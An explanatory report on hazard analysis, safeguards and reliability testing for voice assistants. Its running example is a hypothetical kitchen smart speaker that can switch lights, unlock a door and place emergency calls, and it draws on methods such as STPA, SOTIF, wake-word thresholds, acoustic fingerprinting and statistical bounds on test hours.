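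The document covers one version of one program and is not a peer-reviewed study. No comparable analysis of a commercial voice assistant appears to be public, although manufacturers may have done their own privately. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method to AI more generally, tries it on three case studies, and offers a guideline that allows for systems whose workings and abilities are hard to determine.

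Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. They are the method's leading advocates, and their handbook deliberately omits references, so readers can't check the claim from the handbook alone. A manufacturer can use STPA alongside the older methods. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA and STPA as complementary. A fault tree can add probabilities to a scenario that either method identifies.

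### A car standard for hazards without faults

Carmakers have a formal standard for this kind of danger, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that remain when a car's electronics have no fault. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to pick out a pedestrian in low sun. The standard complements the older ISO 26262, which deals with faults in the electronics.

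*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes two weaknesses behind such hazards: incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Each causes trouble only in particular circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. The kitchen speaker's requirements were incomplete if nobody told its designers that it might mistake television dialogue for an answer to its questions. In that case, the dialogue is the triggering condition. If the microphones can't distinguish "on" from "off" while a door slams, that is a technical limitation, and the slam is the triggering condition.

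The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. One of its examples is a driver who thinks an automated function is active when it is off. A resident who assumes the speaker has locked the door when it hasn't makes the same mistake. ISO excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, for which GlobalSpec quotes the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

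The central idea is a division of everything that could happen into four groups, by whether the engineers know about a scenario and whether it is hazardous. For the kitchen speaker, the groups might contain:

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A line in a film unlocks the front door | The speaker wakes during a film, asks a question and goes back to standby |
| **Unknown** | In early 2018, probably, a private conversation that "answers" two questions and goes to a contact | An untested sound that has no effect |

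The example of an unknown hazardous scenario has to come from the past, since nobody can name one that is still unknown. Analysis and testing turn unknown scenarios into known ones, moving them from the bottom row to the top. Design changes then make known hazardous scenarios harmless or less likely. The aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous group until the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires engineers to assess known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

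The same work points out that a group's size is the number of scenarios in it, not how much risk they carry. A manufacturer could shrink the group greatly by finding and fixing a thousand phrases that start the wrong song, while most of the risk might remain in one undiscovered phrase that opens the door.

ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles only, so a maker of smart speakers can use its ideas by analogy but can't claim to comply with it. The analogy is also weak in places, because the car standards define harm as physical injury or damage to health. An unwanted purchase or a leaked conversation would not count, so the manufacturer has to decide which losses to include. Even carmakers have to define some terms themselves. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes the standard for using the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining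 it.

A carmaker can also restrict an automated function to certain roads and weather, and the car can block it elsewhere. But people expect a kitchen speaker to work during dinner, with the television on and visitors talking, so it can encounter far more unknown scenarios.

### What analysts fail to imagine

In all four methods, people can only write down failures they have thought of. The hospital teams, for example, forgot omitted doses. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people fault trees for a car that fails to start and varied what the trees contained. People were "quite insensitive" to what was missing, and they judged a branch more important when it was split into two. In a later experiment, reported in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), people who saw a shortened tree did not assign the full probability of the missing branches to "all other"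 causes.

A diagram that looks complete can therefore create false confidence. A reviewer probably won't notice if the kitchen speaker's tree has no branch for a child's voice. And if the tree has five branches for purchases and one for emergency calls, purchases may appear to be the greater danger.

Going through every command and every column of the STPA table helps to some extent, because it makes it harder to overlook a call that the device should place but doesn't. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the last step, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in it. Teams can also check their lists against incident reports and recordings of false wake-ups. But if a software update lets the speaker open the garage and nobody adds that command to the diagram, the table will have no row for it, and even a careful reviewer could find every existing cell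 complete.

Still, engineers can rank consequences without knowing their causes or probabilities. Nobody can list every sound that the kitchen speaker might mistake for a request, but the speaker can take only three important actions, and any sound that triggers the lock has the same result, an open door. STPA traces every finding to a loss, so a team can rank its findings by the losses they could cause, as Leveson and Thomas suggest. A manufacturer can use that ranking to decide to work on the lock before the music player. The ranking doesn't show how often a door will open by mistake, and it depends on how much people value money, privacy and physical safety.

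It also lets testers start in the middle of the chain. They can insert the text "unlock the front door" as if the speaker had heard it, when no resident is speaking, and see whether the bolt moves, without waiting for a sound that happens to fool the recogniser.

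## Choosing safeguards and their costs

If a tester inserts the text "unlock the front door" and the bolt moves, one misheard sentence could unlock the house. The manufacturer can add a safeguard at any stage between the microphone and the lock, but each one also blocks some genuine requests or makes users do extra work. Whether a safeguard is worth those drawbacks depends on the action.

### Stricter thresholds

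The wake-word detector is the first place to stop an unintended input. Raising its operating threshold reduces false wake-ups but causes the device to miss more intended ones. It does not stop the device from waking when a newsreader clearly says "Alexa".

An expected-cost calculation shows when a stricter threshold is worthwhile. Suppose a kitchen speaker receives 1,000 genuine requests to switch a light and 100 unintended inputs that resemble one, and the same numbers for unlocking the front door. Let one unit of cost be the annoyance of having to repeat a request. A light that switches by mistake also costs one unit, and a door that unlocks by mistake costs 500. With invented error counts, the totals are:

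| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests refused | 20 | 100 |
| Unintended requests carried out | 10 | 1 |
| Total cost for the light | 30 | 101 |
| Total cost for the lock | 5,020 | 600 |

The strict threshold refuses 80 more genuine requests and prevents nine wrong actions. It is therefore better only if a wrong action is more than about nine times as bad as a repeated request.

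The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a wrong action costs *w* and a refused request costs *m*, the device should act when the probability that the user made the request is above

*w* ÷ (*w* + *m*)

For the light this is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, and for the lock it is 500 ÷ 501, or 99.8%. For an emergency call, failing to act is worse than acting by mistake. If the harm is 500 for a missed call and 10 for a false one, the speaker should call at any probability above 2%.

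The wake-word detector can't apply a different threshold to each action, because it scores the sound before the user has said what to do. The software can apply separate thresholds only after it has interpreted the request. Engineers also have to check that the scores behave like probabilities. A score of 0.57 on the old Echo did not mean a 57% chance that someone had said the wake word.

Apple found a way to reduce the inconvenience of a strict threshold. According to *Apple Explains How Hey Siri Works* (2017), a sound that scores between a lower and an upper threshold doesn't wake the device but makes it more sensitive for a few seconds. A user who repeats "Hey Siri" is then much more likely to wake it. Television dialogue rarely repeats a near match immediately, so false wake-ups rose only slightly, according to Apple.

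A longer wake phrase can also help, as Amazon's longer laughter command did for a single action. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two words, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no extra effort. Apple later did the opposite, and since iOS 17 most of its devices have also responded to "Siri" alone. Apple describes this as a phonetically challenging phrase and relies on later checks to catch the extra mistakes.

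### A second check with a larger model

A second, larger model can check a sound that the small detector has accepted. On the speakers that Schönherr and colleagues tested in 2020, this check ran in the cloud. They inferred its results from the speaker's behavior, counting a false wake-up as accepted by the cloud if the light stayed on for at least two seconds or the speaker answered.

The cloud check accepted about half of the false wake-ups for some wake words, but only 8 of 197 for Cortana. Microsoft's speaker woke by mistake more often than any other, yet only about 0.03 false wake-ups an hour got past its cloud check, which is roughly the HomePod's total rate of false wake-ups. A lenient detector can therefore work well when a strict check follows it, at least if the aim is to avoid unwanted replies.

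The arrangement is worse for privacy because an Echo uploads audio before the cloud decides whether to reject it. The upload lasted at least one or two seconds when the cloud rejected a sound, and could easily last ten seconds or more when the cloud accepted it. The researchers didn't measure how many genuine requests each cloud check refused, so Microsoft's may have been more accurate than Amazon's or just stricter. The device and the cloud examine the same sound, so their mistakes are not independent.

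A second check on the device avoids the upload. In 2017, Apple still ran most of Siri in the cloud, including the main speech recogniser. In the later design Apple describes, a low-power processor runs the first detector continuously and discards audio without the wake phrase. A larger model on the main processor then checks the remaining audio. Recent devices with enough computing power run the whole trigger system locally. Apple gives no error rates for these checks, so a buyer can't compare them with the cloud checks of 2020.

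Schönherr and colleagues go further, suggesting that a smart speaker could transcribe speech on the device and upload the wake word for checking only if the transcript contained a question or command. It would send the rest of the request only after both recognisers agreed. This would prevent most stray conversation from being uploaded, but television dialogue containing a command could still trigger an upload.

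### Fingerprints of broadcasts

Amazon has a separate defence against its own advertisements, which uses *acoustic fingerprints*. An acoustic fingerprint is a compact code that lets software recognise a particular recording even after a television and a noisy room have distorted it. Amazon was working on the problem before the Echo went on sale. Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?* describes a patent from September 2014 that gives a popular sporting event as an example of when a broadcast could wake many devices and overload Amazon's servers.

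VentureBeat's *Why Alexa usually won't respond when someone says Alexa on TV* explains the method. Software divides the sound into short overlapping time windows and measures the energy in several frequency bands in each. It reduces every block of two windows and two bands to a single bit. For example, if the lower band exceeds the upper one by five units in the first window and by two in the second, the difference has fallen and the software records a 0. If the difference had risen, it would record a 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, turning up the television adds about the same amount to all four values and doesn't change the bit.

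Two recordings match if only a small share of their bits differ. VentureBeat's article states this rule backwards, saying that recordings match if their bits "differ enough".

Amazon prepares the fingerprints for known advertisements in advance. The first-generation Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined stored 50 of them and received about 40 new ones a week, mostly for Amazon advertisements then on air. It compared each sound with this list before streaming anything, and Amazon's servers compared it with a larger list. But the Echo also reported matches with commercials that were not on its list. If a false match happened during a genuine request, the user would have to repeat the request.

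Amazon cannot prepare a fingerprint for an unexpected remark on live television, so its servers also compare each request with a portion of the others arriving at about the same time, according to VentureBeat. If the audio matches that of at least two other customers, the servers examine it more closely as a possible broadcast. They also keep some of these fingerprints, which helps when another household plays the same programme later.

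Amazon claimed that as many as 80% to 90% of devices would not respond to such a broadcast. VentureBeat applies this figure to all the fingerprinting methods together, but the 2018 Amazon post quoted in *Alexa Super Bowl Ad Didn't Wake Up Your Echo* applies it only to fingerprints made during the broadcast. Either way, it is the company's own upper estimate. Even at that success rate, if a line of dialogue would otherwise wake 30,000 speakers, 3,000 to 6,000 would still respond.

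Outsiders have found it hard to tell which defence a device uses. Fortune (2018) reports that a user called Asphyhackr suspected Amazon of marking its advertisements by leaving a gap in the high frequencies. He filtered those frequencies out of a recording of "Alexa", and his Echo did not wake. The result fits his theory, but the filter may have removed sound that the detector needed. Amazon credited acoustic fingerprinting instead.

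Fingerprints can't stop a device from responding to a household's own conversation, or to a programme that no other customer's device has picked up. Burger King's re-voiced advertisement showed how easily a new recording can get past a block on an old one. Fingerprinting also creates a privacy risk, because the Echo regularly uploaded its matches, and Schönherr and colleagues warn that Amazon could use them to build a record of what a household watches.

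Amazon has also tried to recognise television sound in general, without a fingerprint of each programme. It trained software on 311 hours of volunteers' recordings to use a sound's frequencies and the times at which it reaches each microphone. Those times show whether the source is moving, but that alone can't distinguish a television from a person sitting still. VentureBeat reports that this method improved recognition of media audio by 8% to 37%, depending on the type of sound.

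### Voice profiles

A voice profile lets a device check who is speaking. To set one up on an Apple device, the owner reads out five phrases, such as "Siri, how's the weather?" The software turns them into a numerical description of the voice and compares later speech with it. Apple runs this comparison first on the wake phrase and then on the whole request. The second comparison is more reliable because it uses more speech.

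Apple distinguishes three kinds of unintended activation: the owner says something similar to "Hey Siri", such as "seriously"; someone else says "Hey Siri"; or someone else says something similar, such as "cereal". A perfect voice profile would stop the last two, as 9to5Mac points out, but not the first. It would also stop most television voices.

Apple measures how often the device accepts an impostor and how often it refuses the owner. A stricter voice match accepts fewer impostors but refuses the owner more often, for instance when a cold changes the owner's voice. In 2018 Apple was still working on recognition in noisy and large rooms. A voice profile can also get worse with use if the software updates it from everyday speech. iMore's *How 'Hey Siri' Works* quotes Apple's warning that if the device wrongly accepts enough voices early on, the profile can become corrupted, and the device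 may then refuse its owner, accept strangers or both.

A shared speaker is a harder case, since visitors and children expect to use it. In 2020, according to Schönherr and colleagues, voice profiles did not affect whether a smart speaker woke, only personal results such as whose playlist or messages it used. A manufacturer could still require a recognised voice to open the lock but let anyone control the light. A recording or a similar voice can fool this check, so it is better at preventing accidents than at keeping out burglars.

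### Detecting speech meant for the device

Even when a device recognises its owner's voice, the owner is usually talking to other people. Device-directed speech detection is meant to distinguish those conversations from requests. It matters most in the follow-up window, when the device accepts requests without the wake word.

Apple uses three kinds of evidence to reject unintended input. One system examines the speech recogniser's competing transcripts. A clear request usually produces few plausible alternatives, whereas background noise produces many. Another system uses only the sound, partly because Apple's recogniser tends to "hallucinate" the wake phrase, which appeared so often in its training data. A third uses the words, so it can reject "Let's go grab lunch" or a conversation about Siri. Television dialogue is difficult for all three because an actor's "What time is it?" is clear,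 sounds like a question and contains the words a user might say.

People often speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately, and at a higher pitch, to machines than to each other. Software can use these differences to detect when someone is talking to a device, though they may shrink as assistants get better at ordinary conversation. Software can also use the previous request. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* cites a study of follow-up questions in which doing so cut false alarms by 20% to 40%.

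A device can use a camera to detect where the user is looking. Schönherr and colleagues describe an experiment with a speaker that activated based on the user's gaze and how loudly they spoke. This reduced accidental activations, but participants worried about having a camera in the room, and the user had to be in the camera's line of sight.

### A vendor's test of its own detector

Attention Labs sells software that decides whether speech is meant for a device before anything transcribes it. Its paper, *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, describes how the software first uses several microphones to suppress sound from other directions, such as from a television. It then scores the remaining speech and multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the previous eight seconds. If the score and the factor are both 0.9, the product is 0.81, which passes the threshold of 0.70.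 If people have been talking to each other and the factor is 0.5, the same score gives 0.45 and the software discards the speech.

From audio alone, the company reports an *F1 score* of 0.86. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted speech that was meant for the device, with recall, the share of device-directed speech that the software accepted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

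A precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.83 give an F1 score of 0.86. A camera raised the score to 0.95. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, so a manufacturer can't use it to determine whether the software is safe enough for a lock.

Precision also depends on how much of the speech in a room is meant for the device. In the paper's breakdown, the audio-only version accepted 83% of device-directed speech and 3.8% of speech between people. Attention Labs' cost estimates assume a home with eight requests and 92 other stretches of speech an hour. At those rates, the audio-only version would accept about 6.6 requests and 3.5 unintended inputs an hour, so only about two thirds of what it accepted would be meant for the device, well below 89%. Part of the gap arises because the company calculated precision for each recording session and then averaged the sessions, while the breakdown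 pools all the speech.

The most common false trigger was a question in television dialogue, such as "What did you say?" The false-trigger rates of 2.1%, and 7.8% with a television on, appear to come from the version with a camera, since the paper reports the lower one alongside an F1 of 0.95, so audio alone might do worse. Raising the threshold to 0.82 cut the television rate to 3.4% but lowered recall by six percentage points. In the same hypothetical home, that would prevent about four false triggers an hour but miss one genuine request every two hours. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff for a lock, but they might not for a light.

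Attention Labs tested its own product on 60 hours of its own recordings, and no outside group has audited the results. The company acknowledges this and calls the figures "indicative rather than established". One comparison also contains an error. Without the eight-second history, the paper reports precision and recall of 0.55 each but an F1 of 0.57, although F1 can't be higher than the average of the two. The history probably helps, but the company built the test to include many remarks whose target is unclear without it, so the benefit in an ordinary home may be smaller.

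### Learning from a user's reactions

Another safeguard acts after the device has transcribed a complete sentence but before it responds. Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung added a memory of past errors to a language model that classifies activations as intentional or unintentional. The software treats a "stop" after a reply as evidence that it should have stayed silent, and a repeated request as evidence that it wrongly ignored the first one. It stores the conditions of each error, such as the type of background noise and the speed of speech, and gives the language model a description of them when the model classifies later activations.

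The researchers' difficult set combined the 1,309 unintentional activations in their collection with 2,258 genuine requests that had problems such as noise or unclear pronunciation. The threshold here applies to the model's confidence that an activation was *unintentional*, so a higher threshold means that the software blocks less:

| Threshold | Unintended blocked, no memory | Unintended blocked, with memory | Genuine accepted, no memory | Genuine accepted, with memory |
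|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.31% | 43.16% | 79.05% | 93.18% |
| 0.90 | 25.44% | 40.72% | 89.15% | 93.49% |
| 0.95 | 2.83% | 17.95% | 99.78% | 97.21% |

At 0.90, the memory improved both results. The software blocked 533 unintended activations instead of 333 and refused 147 genuine requests instead of 245. At 0.85, with the memory, it blocked 159 fewer unintended activations but accepted 319 more genuine requests. At 0.95, it blocked more unintended activations but refused 63 genuine requests instead of 5. The paper's summary mentions only improved acceptance of genuine requests, not this increase in refusals.

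At a threshold of 0.90, the memory helps the software both accept more genuine requests and block more unintended activations. Without the memory, the software would need a higher threshold to accept as many genuine requests, and it would then block even fewer than 25.44% of the unintended activations. But the difficult set includes cases that the researchers used to build the memory. The software made 298 fewer errors overall with the memory, and up to 180 of the corrected errors could be on those cases.

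A separate set of 180 cases provides a cleaner test, but the result is weaker. The software without memory got all of these cases wrong, and adding memory corrected 54.27% of them, while a coin toss would have corrected about half. Because the set contains only errors, it can't show whether memory also made correct decisions wrong. The paper doesn't explain why 54.27% of 180 isn't a whole number of cases. The same users could appear in both sets, so the test provides little evidence of how well memory would work for a new customer.

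The memory also learned from mistakes that people had labeled. In a home, the software would have to infer mistakes from the user's reactions, and silence can mean that the user is annoyed, satisfied or no longer in the room. Saraswat and colleagues did not measure how often the software would infer correctly, and they call their study preliminary.

Even a better version would allow roughly the first mistake of each kind. That may be acceptable for a speaker that keeps answering the same news jingle, but a lock needs protection before its first unwanted opening. At 0.90, the safeguard still let through 776 of the 1,309 unintended activations.

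### Asking before acting

After interpreting a request, the software can ask the user to confirm it. If a film causes the speaker to ask "Unlock the front door?" and nobody answers, the door stays locked. The question also gives a user who said "lock" a chance to correct the mistake. In the San Diego broadcast, requiring a spoken "yes" seems to have prevented purchases.

The Portland recording showed that a spoken answer is a weak safeguard, because the device took background talk as the answer to its question. A manufacturer can have the device ask for something people rarely say by chance, such as a code, or send the question to the owner's phone. But a spoken code takes more effort, visitors can overhear it, and people whose speech the device often mishears may have to say it several times.

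The main objection to confirmation questions is that users tire of them. Someone who switches lights by voice 20 times a day would have to answer 7,300 questions a year. People who nearly always answer "yes" may stop listening to the question and approve mistakes.

Designers can decide when a device should ask for confirmation by comparing the harm the question is expected to prevent with the inconvenience of answering it. Suppose having to repeat a request counts as 1 unit of harm and answering a question counts as 0.1. If one light request in 100 goes wrong and has to be repeated, a question that caught every mistake would prevent only 0.01 units of harm per request, less than the 0.1 it adds. If one unlocking request in 1,000 is wrong and the harm is 500 units, a question that catches 80% of the mistakes prevents 0.4 units per request, more than the 0.1 it adds. But if users start confirming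 out of habit and the question catches only 10% of the mistakes, it prevents just 0.05 units, so even the lock's question adds more harm than it prevents.

A manufacturer should have a device ask for confirmation only before actions that are rare and where a mistake would be serious, and should test whether people still listen to the questions. In a trial with a disconnected lock, for example, the speaker could occasionally name the wrong door when it asks for confirmation, and the tester could count how many users object.

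For actions that people can reverse, a delay may work better than a question. The speaker could announce an order, send a notice to the owner's phone and wait an hour before placing it. Such a delay is useless for a door, because someone may walk through it at once. With an emergency call, waiting for a "yes" could be fatal, because the caller may be unable to speak. The speaker could instead announce the call and place it unless someone cancels within a few seconds. This would allow more false calls, including some triggered by films playing in an empty room.

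### Limits on what voice can do

The manufacturer can also remove the dangerous action from voice control. If voice commands can lock the front door but not unlock it, a misheard sentence can't unlock it through the assistant, even if every other safeguard fails. Testers can check this limit by sending the assistant every form of the unlock command and confirming that the door stays locked.

The limit can apply to only part of an action. A device could accept voice orders below a certain price, or unlock the door by voice only when a resident's phone is nearby. Apple's HomeView uses a similar phone check for personal content. But a nearby phone doesn't prove that its owner gave the command. If the owner is at home watching a film, a command spoken in the film could pass the check.

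These limits most disadvantage the people who benefit most from voice control. Someone who can't easily reach a lock or use a touchscreen may depend on speech to let in a carer. The manufacturer could leave voice unlocking off by default and let owners turn it on for such cases, with a stricter threshold and a confirmation. The default matters because many owners will never open the settings.

### The light and the mute switch

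A light on the device shows people that the microphone is sending sound elsewhere, and it did so reliably on the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart. The light doesn't prevent a false wake-up, but it gives someone a chance to say "stop". It doesn't help a person who is asleep, in another room or unable to see it.

A log of past activations can show people some of the accidental ones they missed, but in the logs of 2020 these were easy to overlook among the genuine requests. Schönherr and colleagues propose listing likely mistakes separately, which might encourage more people to delete recordings, although by then the audio has already left the home.

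The mute switch stops unintended speech from triggering the assistant, but it also blocks every genuine request. In a user study that Schönherr and colleagues cite, most participants preferred unplugging the speaker to muting it. Some didn't trust the button, and others saw no point in a hands-free device that they had to walk over to and touch.

As a compromise, the researchers suggest a mode that users start by saying "Alexa, please start ignoring me". The speaker would then disable its cloud functions and wait for "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa", a phrase that speech on television or in conversation should rarely resemble. The researchers did not test the idea. The mode would suit a family watching a film, but someone who fell while it was on would have to say "Alexa" three times before the speaker could call for help.

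## How many test hours support a claim of reliability

Suppose a manufacturer adds safeguards to the kitchen speaker, then plays it 10,000 hours of household speech, which is more than a year of continuous sound. The front door never unlocks by mistake. Even if the speech and the rooms match real use exactly, which they rarely do, this result is still compatible with thousands of unwanted unlockings a day if ten million people buy the speaker.

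### The rule of three

If mistakes happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the Poisson formula behind the earlier intervals also gives the chance of seeing none in *n* hours:

chance of a clean test = e^(−λn)

At a rate of 0.0001 an hour, a 10,000-hour test has a 37% chance of being clean. At 0.0003 an hour, the chance is 5%. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore

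95% upper bound = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 hours without a mistake, the upper bound is 0.0003 mistakes an hour, or one every 3,333 hours. The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be zero.

The rule also works for counts of requests or test cases. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that turns written requirements into engineering models. The software succeeded in all 604 test cases, which supports a claim that its failure rate is below about 0.5% (3 ÷ 604).

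Other formulas can give much weaker results from the same data. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies very widely but gives cautious bounds. For 604 clean cases, it would give a bound of about 5%, ten times as high. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that developers might be unable to certify a model that is safe enough, and so have to retrain or abandon it.

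A test that allows no mistakes is also hard to pass. A speaker whose true error rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of getting through the required hours without a mistake. One mistake raises the bound from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to support the same limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore accounts for both possible errors, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one, when setting the number of test cases.

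### From one speaker to ten million

If ten million speakers each pick up four hours of speech a day, the total is 40 million hours. At 0.0003 mistakes an hour, they would unlock 12,000 doors a day by mistake. To support a claim of at most one a day, the manufacturer has to show a rate of at most one mistake per 40 million hours, which takes 120 million hours of testing without a mistake. A thousand speakers running nonstop would need nearly 14 years to do this.

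Those speakers would all have to hear different speech, because a thousand copies of the same software listening to the same recording mostly repeat one result. The test would require almost 900,000 times as much television as the 134 hours that Dubois and colleagues used.

The manufacturer also can't restart the clock after each mistake and report only the final clean stretch. Even if nothing changes, a speaker that makes 0.0003 mistakes an hour will eventually run for 10,000 hours in a row without one, after about 64,000 hours on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule for a related problem. The rule uses an upper bound, updated as testing proceeds, on the chance that the next input will reveal a failure not seen before. The guarantee holds no matter when the tester stops, provided the test inputs are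 independent draws from the same distribution.

### The classic arguments

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

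They also asked whether finding and fixing faults could shorten the testing. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and sixth fixes. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show how little a test without failures proves in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after any period without a failure, there is an even chance that the next period of the same length will also have none. This result depends on one way of representing "no opinion", which they admit is unrealistic. Taken literally, it means that 10,000 hours without a failure would leave an even chance of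 a failure in the next 10,000 hours, and the fleet of speakers picks up that much speech in about 22 seconds.

They also cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single test machine would almost certainly never reveal such a fault, but the fleet would accumulate 5,000 years of speech in just over a day.

Even aviation's standard would not eliminate failures among ten million speakers. Littlewood and Strigini quote a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which gives 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. At the same hourly rate, the speakers would have one failure every 25 days on average if each ran four hours a day.

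Tests of self-driving cars face the same problem, measured in miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles and 500 years, because testers would have to count enough deaths to distinguish two similar rates.

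Testing still has some use despite these arguments. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends it. But the standard also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

### Common nuisances and rare harms

Kalra and Paddock's figures are much more encouraging for common events. A clean test would need only 3.9 million miles to match the human rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million to match the rate of reported crashes. The same contrast applies to the kitchen speaker. With invented failure rates, a 10,000-hour test would produce:

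| Mistake | Assumed rate | Expected in the test | Expected in the fleet each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes during television | 1 in 10 hours | 1,000 | 4 million |
| Orders something | 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.1 | 400 |
| Unlocks the door | 1 in 10 million hours | 0.001 | 4 |

The test would measure the rate of false wake-ups to within about 6%, assuming they don't come in clusters. It would most likely record no unwanted orders or unlockings, so it wouldn't show that one is a hundred times as common as the other.

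Safety estimates become less precise as harms become rarer, as data from self-driving cars already in service show. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 544 fewer. That implies about 120 actual crashes, enough to put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85% if the human benchmark is exact. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the company reports a 92% reduction, or 35 fewer. That implies only about three actual crashes, so the true reduction could be between about 77% and 98%.

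*The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, an article by the industry group NetChoice, says Waymo's cars have driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, that would be fewer than the 275 million needed to show that the cars match the human death rate.

A manufacturer can't assume that reducing a common nuisance also reduces a rare harm. An update could halve false wake-ups by making the detector ignore music, yet do nothing about the film dialogue that opens doors. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that a falling rate of takeovers by human drivers in self-driving cars is useful for planning but can't directly support a claim about safety.

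Averages can also hide a lack of evidence about particular situations. If only 100 of the 10,000 clean hours contained children's speech, the bound for those hours is 0.03 mistakes an hour, a hundred times the overall bound. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each situation and updating it with operating data.

### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test result. Engineers may have other reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products. In a Bayesian calculation, they express this prior belief as probabilities and update them with the test result.

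When testing produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior belief, so a convenient but unjustified assumption can make a product look safe. Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% sure the failure rate is at or below an ambitious goal. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

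For a clean test, the pessimistic case is easy to describe. If the goal has been met, the rate is exactly at the goal. If it hasn't, the rate is just above the acceptable limit, where a clean test has most difficulty exposing it. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and *p* the limit, the confidence after *n* clean hours is approximately

θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For the speaker, let the limit be one unlocking a day across the fleet and the goal a tenth of that. To be 95% sure that the rate is below the limit, the manufacturer would need:

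| Prior confidence that the speaker meets the goal | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 131 million |
| 80% | 69 million |
| 90% | 33 million |
| 94% | 9 million |

The benefit is large only for a manufacturer that is already nearly sure the device is reliable. Even with 90% prior confidence, 1,000 speakers would need almost four years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in their example, where an engineer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours only if the engineer essentially believed that beforehand.

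That belief also needs evidence. If a company has used the same development method for *n* products and all of them met the goal, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that the next one will too as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. Eight successes would give a 90% chance. But the company would need long records for all eight to show that they met the goal, and the ninth product would have to resemble them. A speaker that now interprets requests with a large language model may be too different from the earlier products.

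### Testing faster

Engineers can save time by feeding recordings straight into the speaker's software. If the software runs 100 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers, testing 120 million hours of speech would take 50 days. The computing may therefore be affordable, but collecting that much varied and realistic speech probably would not be.

Butler and Finelli point out that checking the results can also take longer than running the test. False wake-ups and unwanted unlockings are easy to check for. If nobody in the recordings addresses the smart speaker, every activation is a mistake, and software can count them. Finding misheard requests is harder because people have to establish what the speaker should have done.

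Simulation can supply more hours of speech, using synthetic voices and computed room echoes. But if every simulated television drama comes from the same text generator, a million hours may contain less variety than a thousand hours of real television. Synthetic voices can also be much easier to recognise than real ones, as the comparison of child voices showed. A manufacturer therefore has more reason to use simulated hours to find faults, or to support its prior confidence, than to count them as equal to real hours in the rule of three.

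Testing the safeguards separately would save time, but the results can predict how often both will fail together only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, both will fail together about once in ten billion hours, or once every 250 days in the fleet. But if a shared cause makes them fail together once in ten million hours, the fleet will have four unlocked doors a day. Butler and Finelli use the same rates for two versions of a program and show that testers could run both for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. The testers would then have no experimental reason to doubt that the versions were independent, even if that assumption made the calculated rate of joint failure a thousand times too low.

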